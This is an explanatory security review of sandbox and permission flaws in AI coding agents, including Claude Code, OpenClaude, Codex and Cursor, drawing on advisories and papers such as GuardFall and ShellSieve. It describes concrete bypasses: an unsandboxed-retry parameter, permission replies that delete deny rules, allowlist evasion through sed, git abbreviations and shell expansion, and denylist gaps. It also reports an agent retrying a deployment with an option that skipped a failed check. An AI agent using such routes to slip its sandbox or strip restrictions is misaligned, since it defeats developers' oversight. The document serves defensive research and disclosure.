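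The user had a control that worked, but it was off by default. Although the project's trust model included the sentence "The model/agent is not a trusted principal," its developers left the decision to the model.

The advisory's tests are weaker than they look. The unit test runs a copy of the function, and the integration test never starts OpenClaude. It only checks that a stand-in for the model returns a call with the parameter set, then prints that it has verified the flaw. According to the advisory, a language model wrote the demonstration and a human researcher checked it. The function is short enough that reading it shows the sandbox could be skipped, but it doesn't show whether OpenClaude would have asked the user before running the command. MITRE assumed that the attack needs no user interaction when it scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

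GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) listed the flaw on 12 May, three weeks before the official record appeared, and gives 0.5.1 as the fixed version. Neither entry describes the fix. OpenClaude's developers could have removed the parameter from the schema or changed the default so that the harness ignored it. A model can still write a field that is not in the schema, so removing the parameter works only if the harness also discards any value the model supplies for it.

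### The same parameter in Claude Code

Claude Code has a parameter and a setting with the same names as OpenClaude's. The model uses the parameter to request a retry outside the sandbox. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* stated that such a retry required the user's approval. By October the documentation was more exact. Who approves the retry depends on the permission mode:

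| Permission mode | Response to a request to retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual or acceptEdits | The developer gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| Auto | A separate model reviews the command |
| dontAsk | Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | The command runs without a prompt |

In Manual mode, then, the parameter is normally only a request. In bypassPermissions mode it is a decision, as it was in OpenClaude.

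Anthropic warns that an allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A developer may have allowed `npm test` because the sandbox would contain the tests, but the same rule lets the tests run without the sandbox. To prevent this, the developer can add an ask rule for the parameter that requests an unsandboxed run. The ask rule takes precedence over a matching allow rule and produces a prompt even in bypassPermissions mode.

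Strict sandbox mode makes Claude Code ignore the parameter, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings file could turn the retry back on after the developer had turned it off in their user settings. This was the same fault as OpenClaude's, except that the untrusted party was whoever wrote the repository, since they may also have written the project's settings file. Since that version, the developer's user setting has taken priority. Project settings also cannot turn off the sandbox's file restrictions, and sandboxed commands cannot edit Claude Code's settings files while those restrictions are on.

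Strict mode does not guarantee that everything the model writes will run inside the sandbox. Mods are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic's change log for 9 November 2026, mods that the model writes now turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes, even if an administrator has required strict mode. Any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox.

Claude Code has a better rule for files that contain passwords and other credentials. Any settings file can add a denial, but none can remove a denial that another file added, so combining settings can only tighten the restrictions.

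### Permission replies that carried rule changes

Long sessions can produce more permission prompts than a developer wants to answer, so Claude Code lets other software answer them. That software might be a security plugin, a team's approval service or a phone app. The developer delegates individual decisions but expects the deny rules to still apply. Anthropic documents that a matching deny rule blocks a call even when a hook has allowed it.

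*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that this guarantee held for each call but not for a whole session. A reply could contain changes to the rules as well as a decision, and Claude Code checked later calls against the changed rules.

A developer who taps "always allow" on a phone wants Claude Code to save an allow rule so that it doesn't ask the same question again. But a reply could also remove or replace rules, and Claude Code's filter checked only additions and replacements of *allow* rules. In the permission check, removing a deny rule can unlock a denied call, which adding an allow rule cannot do, but the filter's designers seem to have assumed that new permissions were the danger. Replies skipped even this filter on three of the four routes by which other software can answer.

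Claude Code's sandbox takes some of its file limits from the same deny rules as the permission check, so deleting a rule also removed any sandbox limit based on it. The harness saved the change to the developer's settings, where it remained in later sessions. Because the settings file stores each rule as plain text without recording who wrote it, the developer could not tell the deletion from an edit of their own.

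A service that answers Claude Code's permission prompts already has a lot of power, since it can rewrite the commands it approves. Fei and colleagues tested whether being able to change the rules added to that power. With the sandbox in strict mode, none of three kinds of rewritten command exposed a protected file in six runs each, but a reply that deleted the deny rule exposed it in all six. A service that could not read the developer's files could therefore get the harness to lift the restriction for it.

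The result was the same on every route tested. With a scripted program in place of the model, replies that deleted the rule exposed the file in six of six runs per route, and plain approvals never did. With two live Claude models, replies that deleted the rule exposed it in 24 of 24 runs, and plain approvals in 0 of 24. Six runs per route are reasonable evidence about ordinary software that does the same thing each time, though they would be too few to measure how often a model gives in to prompt injection. All the runs used Linux, so the sandbox results may not carry over exactly to macOS.

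According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own interface offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Rule changes in a remote reply did not have to meet that standard.

### A condition for safe changes

Fei and colleagues give an exact condition for accepting a rule change. Let *R* be a policy, meaning the full collection of rules, and let M(*R*) be the set of actions that *R* denies. Let *R*₀ be the developer's original policy. The harness is safe if every policy *R* that it can reach during a run satisfies:

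M(*R*) ⊇ M(*R*₀)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains all of". Everything the developer's original rules denied must stay denied, although the policy may come to deny more.

Suppose the folder `keys` contains two files, `old.key` and `new.key`, and the developer has written two rules:

1. Deny reads of everything in `keys`.
2. Deny reads of `keys/old.key`.

M(*R*₀) then consists of two actions, reading `old.key` and reading `new.key`. A service that answers prompts might send any of these changes:

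| Change | Actions denied afterwards | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule that denies `git push` | Both reads and the push | Holds |
| Delete rule 2 | Both reads | Holds, because rule 1 covers `old.key` |
| Delete rule 1 | Only the read of `old.key` | Fails |

Deleting rule 2 is harmless here, but in another project it might be the only protection `old.key` has. A filter that examines only the requested change cannot distinguish these situations, so it must refuse every deletion of a deny rule. A filter that also examines the current rules can accept the deletion of rule 2. Fei and colleagues prove that, in both cases, no safe filter with the same information can accept more changes.

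A program can quickly work out whether the remaining rules cover a deleted one if the patterns contain only one kind of wildcard. With two or more kinds, the problem is coNP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and Claude Code's path rules use three. A filter could use an approximation that sometimes refuses a harmless deletion, but refusing all deletions is simpler and almost as useful.

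M(*R*) must also include what the sandbox refuses. Claude Code's sandbox uses some allow rules to decide which hosts a command may contact or which folders it may write to, so adding one of these rules can make M(*R*) smaller. A designer who considered only the permission check would miss this. Fei and colleagues simulated 20,000 random runs with several filters. A filter that refused only changes to deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs, and Claude Code's actual behaviour lost a restriction in more than half.

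In both Codex and OpenClaude, a tool-call input could change the restrictions themselves. Codex's original policy denied writes outside the workspace, but a working directory supplied by the model could produce a policy that allowed some of them. In OpenClaude, a single parameter removed all of the sandbox's restrictions on a command.

### Recording who wrote each rule

If the harness does not record who wrote each rule, it has to treat every rule as the developer's. For example, if a plugin denies `git push` while a team prepares a release, the plugin cannot lift that restriction after the release, because the harness cannot distinguish it from one the developer wrote.

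If the harness labels each rule with its author, it can let a plugin remove its own rules but no one else's. It accepts a change only if M(R_c) stays at least as large as before for every author c other than the sender, where R_c is the set of rules c wrote. A simpler version accepts a deletion or replacement only when every affected rule carries the sender's label. This version refuses some harmless changes, but it doesn't need to compare patterns, and in the simulation it was about a hundred times faster than the full comparison.

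A developer can lose a restriction even if each step is checked to ensure that any newly permitted action was denied only by the sender's own rules. This can happen when a plugin's rule duplicates one of the developer's. The developer's rule can then be removed without permitting anything new, because the duplicate still applies, and the plugin can later remove the duplicate as its own. Tracking each author's rules separately prevents this.

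Labels also let an agent remove a plugin's rules, and no others, when the plugin is uninstalled. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, labels each extension's rules and removes exactly those rules when the extension stops. Claude Code has no such labels, so if it tried to remove a plugin's rules, it could also delete identical ones the developer wrote.

Labels cannot protect an allowlist, however, because once any author has added a host to the sandbox's list, commands can reach it even if others wanted it kept off. The harness has to refuse the addition or take the list from a source that replies cannot change. The labels need the same protection, since a plugin that could relabel a rule could also delete it. CapScope, a research harness, applies this more broadly by keeping the agent's authority where the model cannot change it.

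### Other agents and relays

Fei and colleagues then tested whether their theory could predict which other products were safe. They read the source code of fourteen agent systems and excluded five, including Cline and aider, because only the developer could answer prompts. They added Progent, a research system for restricting agents, to the remaining nine. These ten systems had thirteen different permission designs.

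The researchers predicted whether each of thirteen designs would keep the developer's restrictions, based on what an outside party could change, how the system combined matching rules and whether it recorded who wrote them. All thirteen predictions were correct. Five designs kept the restrictions and seven did not. In the remaining design, Codex, the permission check was safe but the sandbox was not. The evidence is weaker for four designs because the researchers checked those predictions only against the source code or a policy model, which is close to where the predictions came from. It is strongest for the five predictions they wrote down before running the software.

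Several of the unsafe designs had no deletions but failed because of how they saved an "always allow" answer. In opencode 1.19, an open-source coding agent, the saved rule covered more than the command in the prompt. opencode applied the last matching rule and placed saved approvals after the developer's rules, so an approval could override a denial. Codex also saves broad approvals, but it applies the strictest matching rule, and the denial stayed in effect.

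Gemini CLI assigns priorities to rules, and a deny rule wins a tie. It saved these approvals at priority 950, so the theory predicted that a developer's deny rule in the same settings level would fail at 949 and hold at 950. It did so in all six runs at each value. A harness can avoid the problem by ranking saved approvals no higher than any deny rule, or by saving only the exact call that the developer approved. The opencode project describes its permission system as a usability feature, not a security boundary, but its development version has since adopted a safe way of saving answers.

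Codex ran a command outside its sandbox if an allow rule matched every part of the command. An approval that someone saved to avoid repeated prompts could also remove the sandbox's limits on later commands. Claude Code's documentation describes a similar effect, in which an allow rule approves retrying a command outside the sandbox.

To find out how many developers might be exposed, the researchers examined 70 tools that relay Claude Code's prompts to a phone, web page or chat:

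| What the remote side can send | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Only a decision | 37 |
| A choice among changes that Claude Code or the relay proposes | 25 |
| Rule changes of its own, including deletions | 5 |
| Unclear from the code | 3 |

One of the five was Anthropic's own Remote Control, where the person answering is whoever controls the developer's Claude account. That is normally the developer, so an attacker would first have to take over the account. The other four are fairly well-known open-source projects with more than 40,000 GitHub stars between them, though stars are a poor measure of use.

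### The proposed repair and Anthropic's response

All four answer routes in Claude Code lead to a shared step that applies and saves rule changes. Fei and colleagues put one check there, so it also covers any route Anthropic adds later. The check blocks changes that would delete or replace deny rules. If an allow rule would widen the sandbox, the check either rejects it or saves it only for the current session, where the sandbox does not use it. Other "always allow" answers still work.

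When the check refuses a change, it refuses the whole reply, because accepting the rest would make the harness act on an approval that nobody had given in that form. On two patched builds of Claude Code, the developer's restrictions held in all 42 runs, and ordinary changes still went through.

The repair would break very little. The researchers obtained 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace and found 253 with a hook that could answer a prompt. Only two plugins sent rule changes. Both chose from Claude Code's own suggestions and would keep working after the repair. Claude Code's program file already contained a stricter reply handler that drops deletions, but nothing used it.

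The paper records no reply from Anthropic and reports that the deletion still worked on version 2.1.327, the latest release when the researchers wrote. Anthropic's change log for 30 October to 10 November 2026 lists no fix, although it collapses long lists of bug fixes. The log does include related changes. Since 9 November, a remote client can no longer move a Remote Control session to another folder. Anthropic had also fixed three earlier bugs that let a hook's answer bypass a deny rule, but each affected a single decision rather than the rules themselves.

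Until there is a fix, developers can keep their deny rules in managed settings, which an administrator controls, or in a settings file passed to Claude Code on the command line. Replies cannot change either one. In the researchers' tests, all six attempts to delete a rule in managed settings failed. The sandbox's network list needs separate protection because a reply can widen it without changing a deny rule. An administrator can restrict that list to hosts in the managed settings.

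## Claude Code: a list of read-only commands that could run others

*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways an attacker could use Claude Code's built-in read-only commands, which need no approval, to run any program they chose. RyotaK, a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security, started investigating after Claude Code ran a command without asking, even though the mode that skips approval was off.

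Anthropic fixed all eight flaws, which share the identifier CVE-2025-66032, in version 1.0.93. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) gives the severity as 8.8 out of 10 and notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out in December. The advisory mentions only two causes, a shell variable and short options, so anyone who read it before RyotaK's post appeared in January would probably have greatly underestimated the problem.

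### Names on one list, options on another

Before version 1.0.93, Claude Code checked these commands, including `echo`, `man`, `sed` and `sort`, against regular expressions (patterns that describe text). If a command matched its pattern, Claude Code ran it immediately. The pattern for `sort`, a command that puts lines in order, accepted almost anything that began with that name. It rejected the option that writes the result to a file and the characters the shell uses to chain or redirect commands.

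The design combined an allowlist of command names with a denylist of options. It saved the developer many prompts, but it was safe only if Anthropic knew every feature of these commands that could do more than read, and if the program interpreted the command the same way the pattern did. Each condition failed in four of the eight flaws.

GitLab (2025) lists an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-55284, in which Claude Code treated too many commands as safe and so could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.24, and Anthropic forced users off them.

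### Features that the patterns left out

Three of the flaws RyotaK found came from options that the patterns failed to block. The pattern for `man`, which displays manual pages, blocked the options that choose a program for scrolling through the text, but not an option that chooses a program for showing the page as HTML. The pattern for `sort` missed an option that names a program for compressing temporary files. The `history` command, which lists earlier commands, could also save text to a file, including one that the shell runs whenever it starts.

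All of these are ordinary features described in the manuals, and they bear out the warning from Trail of Bits about option filters.

The `sed` flaw came from the command's editing instructions rather than from a dangerous option. `sed` takes these instructions in a small language that, on many systems, includes a way to run shell commands. The pattern checked the options but accepted any quoted text as instructions, so even a complete list of `sed`'s options would not have prevented the problem.

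### The same words, read in two ways

In the Git case, Anthropic knew about the dangerous option and had blocked its full name. Git also accepts unambiguous abbreviations of option names, so `git status --shor` does the same as `git status --short`. A pattern that matches only the full name will miss these abbreviations.

Another flaw concerned `xargs`, which passes words from its input to a second command. The pattern was meant to allow only six harmless commands as the second command, including `echo` and `grep`. It skipped any options before that command and allowed a value after each one. But some `xargs` options take no value, so the pattern could skip a word as an option's value when `xargs` would run that word as the command.

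A harmless search shows how this kind of parser mismatch works:

```
grep -n TODO notes.txt
```

| Word | Parser that gives every option a value | `grep` |
|---|---|---|
| `-n` | An option | An option that turns on line numbers |
| `TODO` | The value of `-n` | The text to search for |
| `notes.txt` | The text to search for | The file to search |

The command does what the developer wants, but a check that used the first parser would find no file name in it, so a rule protecting `notes.txt` would not apply. Assuming that options never take values would also be wrong, because the 3 in `grep -m 3` belongs to the option and tells grep to stop after three matching lines. The parser has to know which options take values in each program.

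The last two flaws arose from changes the shell makes after the check. Before it starts a program, the shell replaces each variable with its contents and, unless the variable is in quotation marks, splits the result at the spaces. If a variable named `FILES` contains `a.txt b.txt`, the shell turns the three words of `wc -l $FILES` into four. Claude Code's pattern for ripgrep accepted any text without spaces as a search term, although the shell could turn that text into several words, some of them options. In the other flaw, which did not depend on a particular program, Claude Code failed to recognise some of Bash's variable syntax, which can itself run commands, and treated the whole line as a harmless `echo`.

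### Listing what is permitted

According to RyotaK, Anthropic's fix made Claude Code list the arguments it permitted instead of those it blocked. Chester (2025), in *An Evening with Claude (Code)*, examined version 2.0.25, in which each of several commands had a table of safe options and the type of value each option takes. In the table for `xargs`, `-n` takes a number and `-t` takes nothing, so the check no longer relies on a guess about whether the next word is a value. An option missing from the table does not get automatic approval, and neither should an abbreviated option.

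The main advantage of a table of permitted options is that if Anthropic forgets one, the result is an unnecessary prompt, which users will notice and complain about. With a denylist, an omission lets a program run, and no one may notice until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

The new tables did not replace all the old patterns. In version 2.0.25, the pattern for `find` still listed forbidden options. The `sed` table listed only harmless options, but a separate function checked the quoted instructions, using more patterns to detect those that write files, read files or run commands. Chester found that these patterns matched only a particular layout, which `sed` does not require. Claude Code would therefore approve an instruction that wrote to any file on the computer, such as one that the shell runs at startup.

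Anthropic released a fix in version 2.0.31 on 31 October 2025, a week after Chester first wrote to the company. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) records the flaw as CVE-2025-64755. The flaw was in the one part of the `sed` check that was still meant to list everything dangerous. Codex's narrower rule approves `sed` automatically only when it prints a given line or range of lines. That covers a common reason for an agent to use `sed`, and the harness does not have to parse the rest of the language.

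Chester's method would suit a vendor's own tests. At first Chester asked the model to run candidate commands one at a time and waited for each answer. Finding the function that checked commands and calling it without the model was much faster.

### Does checking the text help if the shell changes it?

A table of permitted options is useful only if the check divides the command into the same words as the shell does, which is hard to get right. For example, Vulners' *CVE-2026-24053* describes how Claude Code before version 2.0.74 misread the syntax for overwriting files in zsh, a shell similar to Bash. An agent could use that syntax to write outside the working directory without prompting the user.

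Cursor's allowlist had a similar gap from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) traces it to brace expansion, a shorthand that turns `notes.{txt,md}` into two file names. Cursor's parser mishandled this shorthand, so an unapproved command could run alongside an allowed one.

A harness could start the program without a shell, so that the program receives exactly the words the harness checked. This would have prevented both of RyotaK's expansion flaws, but not the flaws that came from the programs' own features, because Git would still accept abbreviated options and `sed` would still interpret its own scripting language. Agents also rely on the shell to connect commands and fill in file names, so a general command-line tool would be much less useful without it.

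Alternatively, the harness can keep using the shell and ask the developer about any line whose meaning depends on expansion. It then only has to recognise that expansion will happen, not predict the result. This is much easier, though vendors can still get it wrong, as the zsh and Cursor flaws show.

### Codex trusted Git commands by name

OpenAI's Codex CLI had the same weakness in a simpler form. Before version 0.9.0, released in 2025, it automatically approved ripgrep even with options that make ripgrep start other programs, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025). That entry lists a severity of 4.1 out of 10, while HiddenLayer gave the Cursor flaw 9.8. Much of the difference comes from assuming a difficult local attack that needs some user action for Codex, but an easy network attack that needs none for Cursor.

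OpenAI fixed the ripgrep case, but Codex still treated Git commands as safe based on their names. Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, calls this flaw GitPwned. The safe list contained five Git subcommands (`branch`, `status`, `log`, `diff` and `show`), and Codex checked only the word after `git`. Some of these subcommands can write their output to a file the caller chooses. Fogel used one to change the project's Git settings to name a helper program, which Git ran the next time the user compared two versions of a file.

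A command on the safe list skipped both the approval prompt and the sandbox. Skipping the sandbox seems the worst part of the design, because a command that only reads would usually work just as well in a sandbox that blocks writing. With the sandbox in place, OpenAI's mistake about Git would have done far less damage. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, argue that a policy should consider the exact command, its arguments, the folder and the settings that apply there, because the name alone is too little information.

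Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports. Bugcrowd's staff could not reproduce it at first because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse again, and that the harness had nothing to stop the command if the model complied. A direct test of the function that approves commands, like Chester's, would have avoided the argument.

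OpenAI released the fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February and paid a bounty on 17 February. Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026) notes that the flaw had no CVE. Fogel waited until July to publish, but OpenAI had mentioned the Git fix in its release notes and the changed code was public, so anyone who read the code could work out what older versions allowed. Codex CLI does not update itself, so some users were probably still running those versions.

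OpenAI's fix made Codex inspect the arguments. For `git branch`, it lists the safe options and asks about anything else. For the other four subcommands, it blocks five options that can write files or start other programs, so most of the fix was still a denylist. It also does not automatically approve commands that override Git's settings. The new tests passed commands directly to the checking function, without a model.

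The February tests required Codex to approve a harmless Git command even if it pointed Git at another folder. Rapoport (2026) reports in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt* that version 0.128.0, released on 30 April, ended automatic approval for commands of that form. The change makes sense because a project in another folder can have its own Git settings. Version 0.136.0 then dealt with safe commands such as `cat`, which prints a file. These commands only read files, but they ran outside the file sandbox and could read files that an administrator had placed off limits.

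Codex's allow rules still let matching commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* defends this as a way to keep ordinary work moving. Each rule is safe only if someone has judged the command correctly.

### GuardFall: the same gap in open-source agents

The security firm Adversa AI looked for this problem in eleven popular open-source agents. It started with Hermes, where it found that simple changes to a command's spelling could get past a list of 30 forbidden patterns, and then chose ten others by popularity. *GuardFall*, which the firm published on 30 June 2026, reports that ten of the eleven left a gap between the command the model writes and the command the shell runs.

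For each agent, the researchers copied a recorded version of the source code and directly tested the part that checks commands. They rewrote commands in five ways. Four rely on how the shell processes text. For example, the shell removes quotation marks, so `"ls" docs` runs `ls docs`. The fifth uses a different program or option to get the same effect as a forbidden command. Where a check failed, they ran the real product with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and planted instructions, then checked a marker file to see whether the command had run.

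| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Patterns compared with the original text | Hermes failed on all five kinds; opencode missed 16 of 16 cases, Goose 22 of 23 |
| Cline (optional check), Roo-Code | Split the command into words before comparing | Cline missed 2 of 13, Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | The developer's approval | No automatic check to test |
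| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A container, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer | Held until the user chose a documented local mode |
| Continue | Five-step check | None of 21 cases ran without approval |

The figure of ten in eleven therefore covers quite different products. In five of them, rewriting a command defeated a check. Three had no check, and two had a container that worked until someone turned it off. An attack on the developer's computer also needed a model that followed the planted instructions and, in most cases, a setting that ran commands without asking. Such settings are common in automated builds, where nobody is present to approve commands.

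Cline provides the most useful comparison because Adversa ran the same 13 cases against two configurations of Cline's optional check. Eight cases got through when the check used only a denylist, and two got through when it also used an allowlist. The sample is small, but the program and the cases were the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the allowlist. Daniel Vaughan's *GuardFall and ShellSieve* (2026) describes a separate study, ShellSieve, which looked for gaps in 1,709 denylists from real use.

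Continue did best because it works out the words of a command before judging them. Its check has five steps:

1. Split the command into words and remove the quotation marks, as the shell would.
2. Ask the developer if any word contains a variable.
3. If one command contains another whose output it will use, judge the inner command too, and treat the outer one at least as strictly.
4. Ask if the command sends its output to a program that runs code, such as a shell or Python.
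5. Block a fixed list of destructive commands, whatever the user has allowed.

Besides splitting the words correctly, Continue often avoids having to predict what the shell will do by asking the developer to decide. This leads to more prompts for ordinary commands, such as `mkdir -p "$(date +%Y-%m)"`, which creates a folder named after the current month. Step 5 is a denylist, and Adversa acknowledges that it cannot include every option that makes a normal command destructive. Some commands inside quoted text can also get past the check.

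Continue's editor extension blocked or prompted the user about all 24 attacks in the live test. In the command-line version, with the setting that approves commands automatically, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and only the six covered by the fixed list were blocked. Adversa still prefers Continue's check to a container because developers so often switch containers off. But developers often switch prompts off too, and Continue's automatic setting exists because nobody can answer prompts during an unattended run. For those runs, a container looks safer, provided it holds nothing valuable.

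Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could build a similar check in two days, and it wants maintainers to run a shared set of test cases before every release. Its report includes no replies from the maintainers. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes Adversa's lead researcher, Omer Ben Simon, but no maintainers.

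## ShellSieve: how often lists of forbidden commands leave gaps

In one kind of GuardFall test, the researchers replaced a forbidden command with another that had the same effect. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often real denylists allow such substitutions. They built an automated test, ShellSieve, and ran it on 1,709 lists that developers had published on GitHub with their projects. For each of seven file operations, most of the lists that blocked at least one way of performing it failed to block at least one other.

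The June 2026 study assumes that the harness parses every command correctly and applies every rule as written. Any gap it finds is therefore in the list itself, and parser mismatches like those in Claude Code and Cursor would add more.

### When a list counts as fragile

A denylist rule matches the text of a command, but the developer usually cares about the *operation*, which Chen and Lin define as the change a command leaves on the system. Two commands with quite different texts can perform the same operation, and a rule written for one will not match the other.

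A list is *fragile* for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation but admits another. Let P(*o*) be the set of commands, with their arguments, that perform operation *o*, and let B(*L*) be the set that list *L* blocks. Then *L* is fragile for *o* when:

P(*o*) ∩ B(*L*) ≠ ∅ and P(*o*) ⊈ B(*L*)

The first part means that the list blocks at least one of these commands, and the second means that it leaves at least one unblocked. This notation is simpler than the paper's, whose formula for a fully blocked operation contains a stray negation sign.

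Suppose a computer has exactly three commands, A, B and C, that perform operation *o*:

| Commands the list blocks | Commands that still perform *o* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | Not counted |
| A | B and C | Fragile |
| A and B | C | Fragile |
| A, B and C | None | Fully blocked |

The two fragile lists get the same result, although one leaves twice as many gaps as the other. This makes sense against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one gap, but it is harsh if the developer mainly fears accidents, because blocking the commands an agent normally uses would prevent most accidents. The measure would also be a bad target because it does not count the empty list, so a team could improve its score by deleting rules.

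Chen and Lin could not ask every developer what they had meant to block, so they inferred it from the rules. They assumed that a developer who wants to prevent an operation will block at least one command that performs it. This works well for one list they describe, whose six rules all block common ways of displaying `.env` files, where projects often keep passwords. A rule against Python is harder to interpret because ShellSieve has no category for running code, so it treats the rule as an attempt to prevent several file operations. A developer who blocked Python for an unrelated reason could therefore appear to have written a fragile list against deleting files.

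### How the pipeline checks a command

ShellSieve has to determine what each command on the lists can do, along with the other programs on its test system, a standard Debian Linux image. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a command's documentation and proposes arguments that might make it perform one of the seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, or changing its permissions or owner. The command must perform the operation without using a second command.

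ShellSieve then runs the proposal in a sandbox, and a validator compares the system's state before and after. To test deletion, it creates a file, runs the command and checks whether the file is gone. To test reading, it puts a random string in a file and looks for that string in the output. To test permission changes, it requests a setting that differs from the original, because otherwise a command that did nothing would pass. When a proposal fails, the model gets the error message and can try up to five corrections. ShellSieve records a gap when a command the list allows performs an operation the list blocks in other commands.

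The same design would suit other tests of a restricted mode. The model only makes suggestions, so a wrong suggestion wastes a little time but does not affect the results. Chen and Lin chose not to use a second model as the judge, since it could make the same mistakes as the first. The validator also ignores warnings and error codes, because a command that reports an error may still have printed the file. The full evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so a vendor could easily afford to run it before every release.

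Chen and Lin call their figures a lower bound because the model may fail to propose some commands. That is right for the number of commands that can perform an operation. But the share of fragile lists could be too high, because it also depends on a guess about what each list's author wanted, which no sandbox can check.

### What the percentages measure

The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each. Of the lists, 1,000 are for Claude Code, 573 for opencode and 136 for Codex. (The paper's introduction also gives the total number of lists as 1,731.) The Claude Code lists are a random sample from 24,453 repositories. The corpus leaves out lists that developers keep in their home folders, and 1,629 of its lists come from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, many of which are probably small personal projects.

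The main result is that 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists are fragile, depending on the operation. Chen and Lin calculated a separate rate for each operation and counted only the lists that block at least one command for it. For example, if 200 lists block some way of copying a file and 150 of them leave another way open, the rate for copying is 75%, whatever the other 1,509 lists contain.

The range therefore doesn't measure the share of all lists that have a gap, or the chance that an attack succeeds. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) cites it as evidence that "shipped command denylists are 69.0 to 98.6% fragile", which sounds like a finding about vendors' built-in lists, but the range comes from the lists of individual projects.

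The rates stayed above 44.4% at every level of project popularity and above 46.2% for every agent. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but the corpus has only 11 lists from such projects. Four fragile lists out of nine would give 44.4%, so the lower rates for popular projects could easily be due to chance.

Chen and Lin separately examined one vendor's list. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews commands, but an allow rule lets a command skip that review. The harness therefore suspends allow rules for commands on a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. The list omitted one such program, which comes with all common Linux distributions. The omission matters only if the developer has an allow rule that covers the program, since the model would otherwise review the command. Anthropic was still considering the report when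 Chen and Lin wrote their paper, but had already conceded in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### Why the gaps exist, and what closing them would take

One explanation is that the people who write these lists don't know the commands they leave out. Chen and Lin ranked commands by popularity among Debian users and found that less popular commands were more likely to be left out. For deletion commands, however, popularity made almost no difference.

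ShellSieve also reports as confirmed that people who write these lists deliberately leave out versatile commands, which have legitimate uses. The 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that perform only one. These figures are consistent with deliberate omission but don't establish it, because a command that can do more things has more chances to be a gap, whatever the list's writer intended.

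The researchers rejected a third explanation, that list authors overlook commands whose abilities are not obvious. Among commands whose short help page mentions an operation, 40.1% were gaps for that operation, compared with 5.7% of the rest. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a command whose help page mentions an operation is more likely to be able to perform it. A fairer test would look only at commands that can perform the operation and compare how often list authors included the obvious and the obscure ones.

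Completing a list would take a lot of work for some operations and very little for others:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add |
|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 |
| Creating a file | 98 |
| Writing to a file | 97 |
| Deleting a file | 54 |
| Copying a file | 39 |
| Changing a file's owner | 11 |
| Changing a file's permissions | 3 |

The paper's headline figure of 217 therefore applies only to reading. Fully blocking every operation that a list already partly blocks would require adding 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case. For reading, the lists missed between 200 and 222 commands, so the most thorough list covered only about twenty more than the least thorough. A complete denylist looks feasible for permissions, though newly installed programs could create gaps.

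A developer can block many of the 217 commands with a single rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts a wildcard in place of the program's name, so one rule can block every command that mentions a particular file. That rule would also block some harmless commands and miss any that read the file without naming it. The sandbox is a better option. It takes its file limits from the same deny rules, so a single rule against reading a file can stop any sandboxed program from opening it, and the developer doesn't have to think of every command that might. Anthropic had also stopped trying to list everything dangerous for many read-only commands, where it switched from listing blocked arguments to listing permitted ones.

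Some security rules have no equivalent in a command list or a sandbox setting. Yan collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, in which developers write instructions for Claude Code's model, and looked for built-in controls that could enforce the security rules in them. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a rule never to run `npm publish` has a matching control, but there is none for a rule never to put customer secrets in logs, because someone or something has to judge what counts as a secret.

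### From a gap to a real risk

Chen and Lin assume that an attacker knows the denylist and can make the agent propose any command. The first assumption is realistic because many projects publish the list with their code, but controlling the command is harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 prompt injection scenarios. With approval prompts off and no model reviewing the commands, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode was 19.03%.

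Gaps in a denylist can also matter when nobody is attacking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. If a denylist blocks one command for deleting a file, the agent may use another. In one incident Anthropic describes, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. ShellSieve's threat model covers only attackers, so it leaves out this risk, which developers may well face more often than attacks.

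The seven operations also don't include sending data over a network, which an attacker usually has to do to steal a project's passwords. The study did not test whether denylists prevent this, because that would have required simulated servers.

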